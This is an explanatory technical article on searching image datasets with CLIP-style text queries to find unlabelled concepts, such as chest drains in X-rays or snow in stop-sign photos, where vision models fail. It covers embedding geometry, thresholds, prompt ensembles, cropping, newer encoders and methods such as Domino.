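# Searching image datasets by text for unlabelled concepts linked to model errors

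## Why unlabelled concepts matter and how text can find them

Developers usually judge a computer vision model by its average accuracy, the share of test images on which its output matches the label. A model with a good average can still fail on most images with a particular feature, such as snow, a hat or a tube in a patient's chest. If the dataset has a label for that feature, developers can use it to select those images and count the errors, but otherwise they first have to find the images some other way.

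Text search is an easy way to find concepts, meaning features of an image that words can describe and that have no label in the dataset. The search uses a retrieval model, which is an image-text model such as CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. The retrieval model places images and text in one vector space, so it can rank every image in the dataset by how well it seems to fit a short description. An investigator can then count the errors that the model under test, the vision model being investigated, makes on the highest-ranked images.

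### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model has to detect the stop sign in each of a dataset's 1,000 photographs. It misses 100 of the signs, so its accuracy is 90%. Snow appears in 100 of the photographs, and the model misses the sign in 55 of these and in 45 of the other 900. Nobody has labelled the snow, so an investigator searches for it with a text query, which selects 80 photographs, 60 of which show snow.

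| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | All the images in a dataset that show a given concept or combination of concepts | The 100 photographs with snow |
| Prevalence | The share of the dataset that shows the concept | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Error rate | The share of a set of images on which the model under test is wrong | 55% with snow, 5% without |
| Reference set | The images with which one compares a slice or retrieved set | The 900 photographs without snow |
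| Error gap | The error rate on the slice or retrieved set minus the error rate on the reference set | 55% − 5% = 50 percentage points |
| Query | The text, or set of texts, that describes the concept to the retrieval model | "a photo of a stop sign in snow" |
| Retrieved set | The images that the query selects, whether or not they show the concept | 80 photographs |
| Precision | The share of the retrieved set that shows the concept | 60 / 80 = 75% |
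| Recall | The share of the images showing the concept that the query retrieved | 60 / 100 = 60% |

Other words for a slice, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out, are subgroup, subpopulation and stratum.

The overall error rate is an average weighted by prevalence (10% × 55% + 90% × 5% = 10%), so a rare slice has little effect on it. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs showed snow and the model missed the sign in every one, those misses would add one percentage point to the overall error rate.

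Researchers use different reference sets. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) compare the slice with its whole class, including the slice itself, and count the model as underperforming when the gap exceeds a threshold, such as 20 percentage points. The second method always gives a smaller gap, equal to the first gap multiplied by one minus the concept's prevalence in the class. For snow, the gap is 45 points instead of 50, a small difference, but for a concept that appears in half the images, the gap would be halved.

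### Hidden stratification in chest X-rays

The best-known case comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and the clinical outcomes of its use. The paper traces the problem to labels that are coarser than the variation in the images. For example, a single label for lung cancer covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge.

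Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The public CXR-14 dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains, the tubes doctors commonly use to treat a pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on this dataset and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set by hand so that the team could measure the network's performance separately on cases with and without a drain.

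The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, which raised the overall figure. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are at little risk, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would have overestimated how well the model worked for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

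The gap probably arises largely because the network learned to detect drains. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and that radiologists often miss them. This difficulty may well contribute to the gap.

The same team tested whether such gaps could be due to chance, using CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only. In some cases, its accuracy on the worst narrow class was more than 30 points below its accuracy on the broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class, the variance in accuracy between the groups fell by 66% on average, so most of the spread was related to the content of the images. They also removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data, which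 lowered accuracy by 14 points on dolphins but only 4 points on marine mammals as a whole.

Later work suggests that the drain problem is common but avoidable. In a 2021 BMJ Open article, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a more comprehensively trained network and found its detection of pneumothorax statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined. By contrast, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six image-text models on pneumothoraces with and without drains, and five did better with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall score adjusted for how common the condition is. The sixth did not, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it had detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another dataset. Models can use drains as a shortcut because drains are much more common in images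 that show pneumothorax. In the pneumothorax data used in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), 74% of the positive cases had a chest drain, against 11% of the negative ones.

CXR-14 still has no drain annotations, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports the same workaround for CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach in medical imaging is still to slice data by the attributes recorded in the dataset. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures do not always match those attributes.

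Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can label every subgroup in advance (schema completion), but this takes a lot of time and covers only the subgroups they thought of. An auditor can look through the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may miss a rare one. A clustering algorithm can also propose groups. Simple clustering found the drains (17% of the images in the high-error cluster had one, against 84% in the low-error cluster) but nothing useful in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. Text search is closest to schema completion because someone still has to think of the concept, but the retrieval model replaces most of the labelling.

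### How images and text come to share a space

A retrieval model like CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

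For each training batch of N image-text pairs, the encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, all scaled to length one. The cosine similarity of an image and a text is then the dot product of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every text gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to matched pairs and N² − N to mismatched ones. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion mismatched pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of matched pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

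Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and let $\tau$ be a positive number, the temperature, which the training also adjusts. The quantity that training minimises is the symmetric cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all N texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. The loss is symmetric because both directions count equally. The temperature controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. At CLIP's starting value of 0.07, a text that is 0.1 more similar to an image than another text gets about four times the probability. At 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues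 allowed, it gets about 22,000 times the probability.

Open-ended queries are possible because this loss does not depend on a fixed list of classes. Earlier models that learned from web images at large scale could only predict one of 1,000 or 18,291 fixed classes, whereas CLIP's text encoder accepts any short string. People who post photographs mention details such as snow, hats and scaffolding, and the model's embeddings must represent these details to match the photographs to their captions. In effect, the captions supply labels that a dataset's owner never made. To cover a wider range of subjects, Radford and colleagues gathered their image-caption pairs with 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. CLIP matched the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled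 images on which that network was trained.

The same training also limits what text can find, because it teaches the encoders to represent a detail only if it helps tell one caption from another. Li and colleagues warn that incomplete or generic radiology reports can leave a model unable to detect subtle differences between images. Retrieval is also worse for concepts that are rare in web data, according to earlier work reviewed in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026).

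Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged, so there is no particular score at which an image starts to count as showing the concept. Images and texts also need not lie close together in the shared space. Sourget and colleagues found a pronounced gap between image and text embeddings in four of their six models. Similarity scores are therefore useful for ranking images against each other, but much less useful for deciding whether any one image shows the concept.

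### From CLIP to the search for failures

CLIP's training loss predates CLIP. Radford and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper on metric learning, and its use on images with text to medical imaging research from 2020. In 2022 several groups began to use CLIP's embedding space to study the errors of other models. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clustered errors in that space. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trained a linear classifier there to separate a model's mistakes from its correct predictions, then looked for the captions that lay furthest towards the mistakes. Both methods start with errors and produce descriptions of them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction, with an interactive tool in which users type a description and look for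 failures among the results. More recently, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to assign a predefined list of attributes to every image, and found that one classifier often failed to recognise people in hats. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses language models to propose the failures to look for.

### The procedure in outline

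A search for one concept has five steps:

1. Choose a concept and write a query for it.
2. Score every image by the similarity between its embedding and the query's.
3. Select the images with the highest scores.
4. Check which of them really show the concept.
5. Compare the error rate of the model under test on those images with its error rate on a reference set.

Johnson and colleagues used essentially this procedure to check 180 guesses by user-study participants about where an object detector fails. Going through every photograph for every guess would have taken too long, so they ranked the photographs of the relevant object by CLIP similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a [class] and [...]". They inspected the top of each ranking and kept up to 40 images that matched the guess according to a written guide. Their reference set was the 100 images most similar to the plain prompt "a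 photo of [class]". With 40 images, a single error changes the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a sample of this size can reveal a large gap but not reliably a small one.

The fourth step, checking the retrieved images, is the easiest to skip. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of visual representations in the brain, used CLIP to search about 120,000 everyday photographs. Many of the retrieved images did not clearly show the concept, so the study added a second model to verify each one. In the stop-sign example, an investigator who skipped the check would count errors on all 80 retrieved photographs. If the model under test fails at its usual rates, it misses 33 signs in the 60 photographs with snow and 1 in the 20 without. The measured error rate would be 42.5%, although the true rate for snow is 55%.

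## Turning a text query into a set of images

The retrieval model has to process each image only once. With $f$ as the image encoder and $g$ as the text encoder, the score $s_i$ of image $x_i$ for a query $q$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, $v_i$ and $t$:

$$v_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_i)\rVert},\qquad t = \frac{g(q)}{\lVert g(q)\rVert},\qquad s_i = v_i\cdot t$$

The investigator sorts the images by score and takes either the first $k$ or all those above a threshold. The image embeddings stay on disk, so each further concept needs only one pass through the text encoder and one round of dot products.

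Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate seldom has a clear meaning. For a simpler example, suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first grows with the amount of snow in a photograph, the second grows with the amount of greenery, and the third is the same for every photograph. The query "a photo of a stop sign in snow" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and "a photo of a stop sign in summer" has (0, 0.8, 0.6).

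| Photograph of a stop sign | Encoder output | Embedding | Score for snow | Score for summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deep snow | (3, 0, 4) | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| B: snow and a few fir trees | (12, 9, 20) | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| C: a hedge and the last patches of snow | (9, 12, 20) | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| D: green trees, no snow | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0 | 0.96 |

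For the snow query, the ranking is A, B, C, D, and $k = 2$ selects A and B. Without the division by length, the scores would be the dot products 3, 12, 9 and 0, and B and C would rank above A just because their vectors are longer.

### Why a threshold does not carry over between queries

A threshold of 0.45 also selects A and B for the snow query. If the investigator reuses it for the summer query, all four photographs pass, including the one in deep snow, although they are still ranked correctly (D, C, B, A).

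To see why, let $\mu$ be the mean of all the image embeddings. Each score is then a sum of two parts:

$$s_i = \mu\cdot t + (v_i-\mu)\cdot t$$

The first part is the query's average score over the dataset. It is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it differs between queries. In the example it is 0.36 for snow and 0.77 for summer, so a threshold of 0.45 is above average for snow and far below average for summer.

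These averages are not close to zero because CLIP's image embeddings lie in one narrow cone rather than pointing evenly in all directions. Its text embeddings lie in another cone. The distance between the two groups is called the modality gap, and *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. According to the research reviewed in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the separate cones already exist when the encoders have random weights, and training does not merge them. When researchers shifted the two groups towards each other, the loss went up.

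*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) plotted matched image-text pairs from two versions of CLIP and from FLAVA, and in all three models the images and texts formed separate clusters. A common remedy is to shift the embeddings so that the two means coincide. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference in means explains most of the gap, but not the whole mismatch between the two groups. Ranking images by a single query doesn't require the shift, because subtracting $\mu$ from every image embedding changes all the scores by the same amount and preserves their order, unless the investigator then rescales the vectors.

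Setting a separate threshold for each query is better. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) kept images that scored at least three standard deviations above the query's mean. This corrects for differences between queries in average score and spread, but not in how common the concept is. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of the images pass whether the concept is frequent or absent. Under any distribution, at most 10% can pass (by Cantelli's inequality), so the rule must miss some images of any concept that appears in more than 10% of the dataset.

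A threshold with a fixed meaning, such as "a 50% chance that the image shows the concept", requires labels. One method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ matches the share of images with score $s$ that people judged to show the concept. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this type of calibration and notes that a model can rank examples correctly but still give poorly calibrated scores. Because average scores differ between queries, an investigator would probably have to refit $a$ and $b$ for every concept.

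### Comparing a query with an alternative

The scores can also serve for zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without any labelled examples. The investigator writes a text for each class, for example "a photo of a person wearing a hat" and "a photo of a person not wearing a hat". If an image's scores for these two texts are $s_+$ and $s_-$, a softmax turns them into a probability:

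$$P(\text{hat}) = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature from training. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability is 88% when $s_+$ exceeds $s_-$ by only 0.02. The image counts as showing a hat if the probability exceeds 50%, which happens whenever $s_+$ is larger than $s_-$.

Ranking by one query assumes only that images with the concept tend to score higher than images without it. It always returns $k$ images, even if the dataset contains no hats. Classification can return any number of images, including none, so it also gives a rough estimate of prevalence. But it assumes that every image fits at least one of the texts, and that no text tends to score higher than the others regardless of the image. The second assumption fails in the stop-sign example, because the summer query has the higher average score. Photograph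 B contains more snow than greenery, but it scores 0.48 for snow and 0.77 for summer, so a softmax would assign it to summer.

Two texts that differ by a single word are likely to have similar averages, which favours pairs such as "wearing a hat" and "not wearing a hat". But Moayeri and colleagues observed that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so the two embeddings may be almost identical, and the small difference between them may have little to do with hats. Where a natural opposite exists, such as "old" for "young", it seems safer than "not young".

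One can also express negation and combinations of concepts in the selection rule instead of the text query. Moayeri and colleagues found that one long query worked poorly because some words dominated others. To find images of a dog on a beach at sunset, they encoded "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately and kept the images that passed the threshold for all three. For skis without snow or people, they required a high score for skis and low scores for snow and people. The method is plausible but unproven, because they illustrated it with a few retrieved photographs and did not measure its precision.

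### Prompt templates and ensembles

CLIP learned from captions, so investigators insert the concept into a caption-like template, such as "a photo of a hat", instead of using the bare word "hat". A template can also supply context. For a setting such as "in a tree", Moayeri and colleagues suggest either a general prompt ("a photo of an object in a tree") or an average over prompts, one for each class of object.

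Most researchers combine several prompts for each concept, which is called prompt ensembling. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP could label people's attributes in driving scenes and celebrity photographs. For age, they put "young" and "younger", or "old" and "older", into templates about a person, a man, a woman, a guy and a lady. They gave each class the same number of comparable prompts so that the wording would not favour any class.

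There are two ways to combine the prompts. The original CLIP method averages the text embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_M$ of a class and scores each image against the average:

$$v\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}t_m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v\cdot t_m$$

The equation shows that this is the same as averaging the image's scores over the prompts, except that the average may be rescaled. The result is a linear classifier, so with two classes, a flat boundary through the embedding space separates them.

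Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse the order. They apply the softmax to the scores of all the prompts from all the classes, and only then average within each class. This makes the classifier non-linear, because the softmax gives far more weight to the prompts that fit the image best. Take a photograph of a man in a hat, with these invented scores:

| | "a photo of a man..." | "a photo of a woman..." |
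|---|---|---|
| "...wearing a hat" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "...not wearing a hat" | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Averaging first gives 0.26 for a hat and 0.265 for no hat. At a temperature of 0.01, this makes the probability of a hat 38%, so the classifier gets the image wrong. Applying the softmax first gives the two hat prompts a combined probability of 88%. The best-matching prompt determines the result, and the poor fit of the prompt about a woman in a hat has little effect.

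The gains were mostly modest. On CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, the non-linear method raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.60 to 0.64 for hats and from 0.16 to 0.28 for goatees, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.29 for baldness. For hats, using several prompts mattered more than how they were combined, since a single pair reached only 0.47.

Extra prompts can also change the concept being searched for. When Gannamaneni and colleagues added words such as "sickly" to their search for pale skin, recall rose from 0.41 to 0.81, but precision fell from 0.11 to 0.07. They suspect the wider definition was the cause.

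The non-linear method needs alternative concepts to include in the softmax. An investigator ranking images by a single concept can instead average the prompt embeddings or give each image its highest score across the prompts. The second option has a similar effect to the non-linear method.

### How many images to take

The choice of $k$ limits precision and recall for any retrieval model. If $n$ images show the concept, precision is at most $n/k$ when $k$ is larger than $n$, and recall is at most $k/n$ when $k$ is smaller. In the dataset of 1,000 stop signs, 100 of them in snow, at least half the images in a retrieved set of 200 have no snow, and a set of 80 misses at least 20 of the snowy images.

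Low precision usually harms error measurement more than low recall does. It biases the measured error rate, as in the stop-sign example, and taking more images does not remove the bias. A small $k$ mainly makes the estimate noisier if the top images are typical of the slice, but they may not be. With a true error rate of 55%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for 20 images and 6 for 80.

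Since nobody knows $n$ in advance, a sensible approach is to look at a few images at several depths in the ranking and set $k$ where the concept starts to become rare. The right $k$ will differ between concepts, as the right threshold does.

### Cropping to the object of interest

A retrieval model usually shrinks an image before encoding it. The CLIP version that Gannamaneni and colleagues used takes images 224 pixels square and divides them into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. If a street scene 2,048 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, a pedestrian 100 pixels wide becomes about 11 pixels wide, roughly a third of the width of a patch, and a detail such as a hat is lost.

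Newer models have not solved this problem. Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, tested 14 open encoders on small details in high-resolution photographs. When given the full image, every model scored within 10 points of chance.

The usual remedy is to crop each object and treat the crops as the dataset. Gannamaneni and colleagues started from the bounding boxes that came with their driving datasets. They extended the shorter side of each box to make a square, so that resizing would not distort the person. They discarded boxes with an area under 1,000 pixels in a simulated dataset and under 25,000 pixels (about 158 by 158) in two real ones.

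Filtering out small boxes removes mostly distant pedestrians, whom a detector is probably most likely to miss, so an error gap measured on the remaining crops applies only to people near the camera. If the investigator crops images using the tested model's own detections, the pool will also exclude the objects that the model failed to detect.

Cropping suits concepts that belong to the object, such as a hat, but it removes the background that a query about snow or a beach depends on. An alternative is to compare the text with each patch of the image separately. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIPSv2*, trained an encoder with this in mind. Given only the names of 150 classes, it marked their regions in everyday scenes with an average overlap of 24.7% with the correct regions, compared with 15.6% for a similar-sized version of Google's SigLIP 2. This is still too inaccurate to replace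 cropping where boxes exist.

### Searching very large pools

For most test datasets, an investigator can compute the query's dot product with every image embedding. A million embeddings with 512 coordinates take up about 2 gigabytes. Scoring them against a query requires about half a billion multiplications, which takes well under a second on an ordinary computer.

A pool of a billion images needs a nearest-neighbour index, which compares the query with only some of the embeddings. One common design sorts the image embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. This approximate search can miss some of the true top $k$. It also leaves most images without a score, so the investigator must estimate the mean and standard deviation of the query's scores from a random sample.

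Shorter embeddings also save space. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model whose embeddings have 3,072 coordinates. Its training applies the loss to the first 768 coordinates, the first 1,536 and the whole vector, so users can keep just the first 768, which take a quarter of the storage.

### Querying the features of another vision model

Text queries are not limited to models that trained on text. Moayeri and colleagues found that a simple linear map can carry the features of many other vision models into CLIP's space, a method they call text-to-concept. They ran the ImageNet training images through both the other model, $f_s$, and CLIP's image encoder, $f_{\text{CLIP}}$, and chose a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise the average squared distance between the results:

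$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\lVert W^{\top}f_s(x)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

For any new image $x$, the vector $W^{\top}f_s(x)+b$ lies in CLIP's space. The image's score for a query is the cosine similarity between this vector and the query's text embedding. The same fitted map works for any number of queries. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map affine so that it would add as little as possible to what the other model already represented.

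The method worked well for broad categories. Some models trained on ImageNet without labels sorted its images into 17 broad classes with 85% accuracy. On RIVAL10, a dataset with labels for 28 attributes, scores from an ordinary ImageNet classifier detected the attributes with an AUC of 0.8. Most models recognised colours better than CLIP, but they read digits only slightly better than chance.

An investigator could apply this to the model under test to see whether its features represent a concept. But a model that represents hats badly will also rank images of hats badly, and the images it fails to retrieve may well be the ones on which it makes errors. A separate retrieval model will also miss some images, but it is less likely to miss the same ones.

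### Encoders since CLIP

Much of the research on finding model failures used the original CLIP, but much better retrieval models were available by late 2026. The strongest open model with separate image and text encoders is probably Clipstral, which Mistral released on November 30, 2026. In Csákány's comparison of 14 open encoders on 37 benchmarks, it came first in retrieval and second in classification, behind models about twice its size.

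Part of the progress since CLIP comes from the loss. The model in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 10 billion images to judge, separately for each image-text pair in a batch, whether the two belong together. In principle, this makes each score meaningful on its own, which CLIP's loss does not. But the score reflects the chance that the text is the image's own caption, and a photograph of a hat may have a caption about something else. The model also learns to write captions and to locate the things they mention, and some versions keep an image's original proportions.

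Training at larger scale also helped. Meta's Perception Encoder kept CLIP's basic loss, but Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, used 5.4 billion image-text pairs and batches four times as large as CLIP's. They then trained it on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. This last step raised its recall@1 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, from 53.1% to 58.1%. (Recall@1 is the share of captions for which the right photograph ranks first.)

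Better captions matter especially for concepts that ordinary web captions leave out. Cao and colleagues give the examples of a panda's pose, the autumn leaves behind a car, and a picture being a cartoon. They had a language model write fuller captions, but these worked worse on their own because the extra detail made the captions in a batch too easy to tell apart. Alternating them with simpler captions raised text-to-image recall@1 on another benchmark, Flickr30K, from 81.7% to 85.4%.

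The largest change is in architecture. Recent embedding models adapt multimodal language models, which already process images and text together (*Generative Embedding Benchmark*, 2026). In Gemini Embedding 2, a single network encodes both kinds of input and averages its output into one vector. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) presents a family of models of this type with open weights and training data. The largest of them beats Google's published result on DOCCI, a benchmark with long, detailed captions. An open model is useful to an investigator who is not allowed to send the images, such as X-rays, to an outside company.

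| Model | Recall@1 on COCO | Recall@1 on DOCCI | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 (2021) | 36.5% | 40.4% | 75.5% |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 (2025) | 56.1% | not given | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder G/14 (2025) | 58.1% | not given | 85.4% |
| TIPSv2 g/14 (2026) | 60.7% | 72.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (2026) | 62.9% | 93.4% | not given |

The first four rows come from Cao and colleagues and the last from Shanbhogue and colleagues. Differences of a few points between papers mean little. For example, DFN, another CLIP-style encoder, scored 63.1% on COCO in Tschannen and colleagues' table, while a higher-resolution version scored 55.6% in Bolya and colleagues'. Meta CLIP 2, a more recent Meta family, is hard to rank for retrieval. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks it alongside SigLIP 2 and Perception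 Encoder, but as a component of multimodal language models, which is a different task.

The retrieval benchmarks also differ from a search for failures because they test whether an encoder can match a whole caption to its photograph, and several details in the caption can help. A query about hats depends on one detail, which may be small and may not appear in the photograph's caption. The large gains since CLIP make a newer encoder the sensible default, but they don't measure how much better it will find any particular concept.

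## Choosing which concepts to query

A retrieval model can only rank images for a concept that someone has thought of. These concepts can come from a list that experts wrote in advance, a language model, or the errors of the model being examined.

| Source of concepts | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list | Experts' knowledge of where the system will operate | An error rate for each listed concept or combination | Anything not on the list |
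| A language model | The name of a class or task | Plausible concepts, some of which may not occur in the dataset | Failures that nobody would guess from the name |
| The errors | Images, labels and predictions, plus a source of phrases | Words or phrases associated with errors | Concepts with few errors in the dataset, or that the phrases do not mention |

### Lists fixed in advance

Developers of safety-critical systems often already have a list of concepts in their operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which a system must work. For a driving system, these include the weather, the light and the people on the road. For pedestrians, the list might cover age, clothing colour and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden), each with a few possible values. Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) point out that upcoming safety standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road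 vehicles, stress complete data, and that safety experts mostly define completeness through an ODD.

Their method turns the list into a table by using CLIP to assign each image a value on every dimension. A search algorithm called SliceLine then looks for values, and pairs of values, that have a high error rate and cover a reasonable number of images. The number of candidates grows quickly as the list gets longer. Nine dimensions with two values each give 18 single values and 144 pairs.

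They tried this on a classifier that recognised 94.4% of celebrity photographs as showing a person. The seven highest-ranked results all combined a hat with some other attribute. According to the dataset's own labels, the worst combination was women in hats, where the classifier was wrong in 69% of 2,947 photographs. It often labelled them "artifact" instead, probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

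Every result is a phrase from the list, so a developer knows which images to collect for retraining. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a weakness along a dimension missing from the list. Listing a concept is also not enough if the retrieval model recognises it poorly. Before the researchers corrected for CLIP's labelling mistakes, the top result was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP is very poor at identifying pale skin.

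### Proposals from a language model

Where no expert has written a list, a language model can produce one for each class. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds in which each class of object could appear. It suggested deserts and caves for a sea lion, and construction sites and military training for lipstick. For each image that the tested model had misclassified, CLIP then chose the best-fitting background from the class's list, and Chegini and Feizi kept the ones it chose most often. In one of their examples, the model misclassifies a wallet in a jungle as a mushroom.

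It is practical to ask ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But ChatGPT is given only the class name, so some of its suggestions, such as a husky under water, may not match any image in the dataset. CLIP also assigns every image an uncommon background from the list, even when the object is in an ordinary setting.

A more serious problem is that the method counts backgrounds only among the errors. For the tench, a freshwater fish, most errors occurred on images of a person holding the fish, and Chegini and Feizi infer that such images were rare in the training data. But anglers usually photograph a catch in their hands, so hands may be just as common in the tench images that were classified correctly. Checking this would require comparing the error rates for tench images with and without hands.

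The backgrounds did help repair the models. Retraining the last layer of each model with synthetic images of the chosen backgrounds improved accuracy on difficult groups by about 21%. Among the 40 models compared, two models from the same family typically shared more than 80% of their errors (the errors both made divided by all the errors either made). A concept that exposes a weakness in one model is therefore worth querying for others in its family.

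Like GH-ESD, HiBug uses a language model to generate ideas before the search. The interactive tool by Gao and colleagues uses one to suggest further topics as the user finds failures.

### Domino: clustering the errors

Starting from the errors can reveal a concept that neither an expert nor a language model would have suggested. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, does this by embedding the images, clustering them and describing the clusters.

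For the first step, CLIP embeds every image in a labelled validation set. The second step fits an "error-aware" mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of clusters. Each cluster $S_j$ has a size, a normal distribution for the embeddings $z$, and probabilities for the true labels $y$ and the predictions $\hat y$ of the model under test. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise

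$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The embedding term groups images with similar content. The last two terms group images with the same label and the same prediction, so missed stop signs and false alarms tend to end up in different clusters.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. If a prediction is twice as probable in one cluster as in another, $\gamma = 1$ favours the first cluster by a factor of 2, while $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, favours it by a factor of 1,024. This extra weight keeps the embedding's many coordinates from outweighing the errors. They also tried the simpler approach of adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate, but the clusters often missed the weak slices, probably because the other coordinates outweighed the loss. A smaller $\gamma$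 gives more coherent clusters, but the model under test may do well on them.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels, measured by adding up the differences in probability over the classes. If a cluster consists entirely of stop signs and the model misses 55% of them, the differences are 0.55 for "sign" and 0.55 for "no sign", a total of 1.1. If the model misses 5%, the total is 0.1. A cluster with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would score zero however many errors it contained, so it matters that the clusters separate misses from false alarms.

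In the third step, Domino describes each cluster by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the cluster's most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For celebrity photographs, a language model filled in 30 templates to produce the phrases. For ImageNet, the phrases were the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of".

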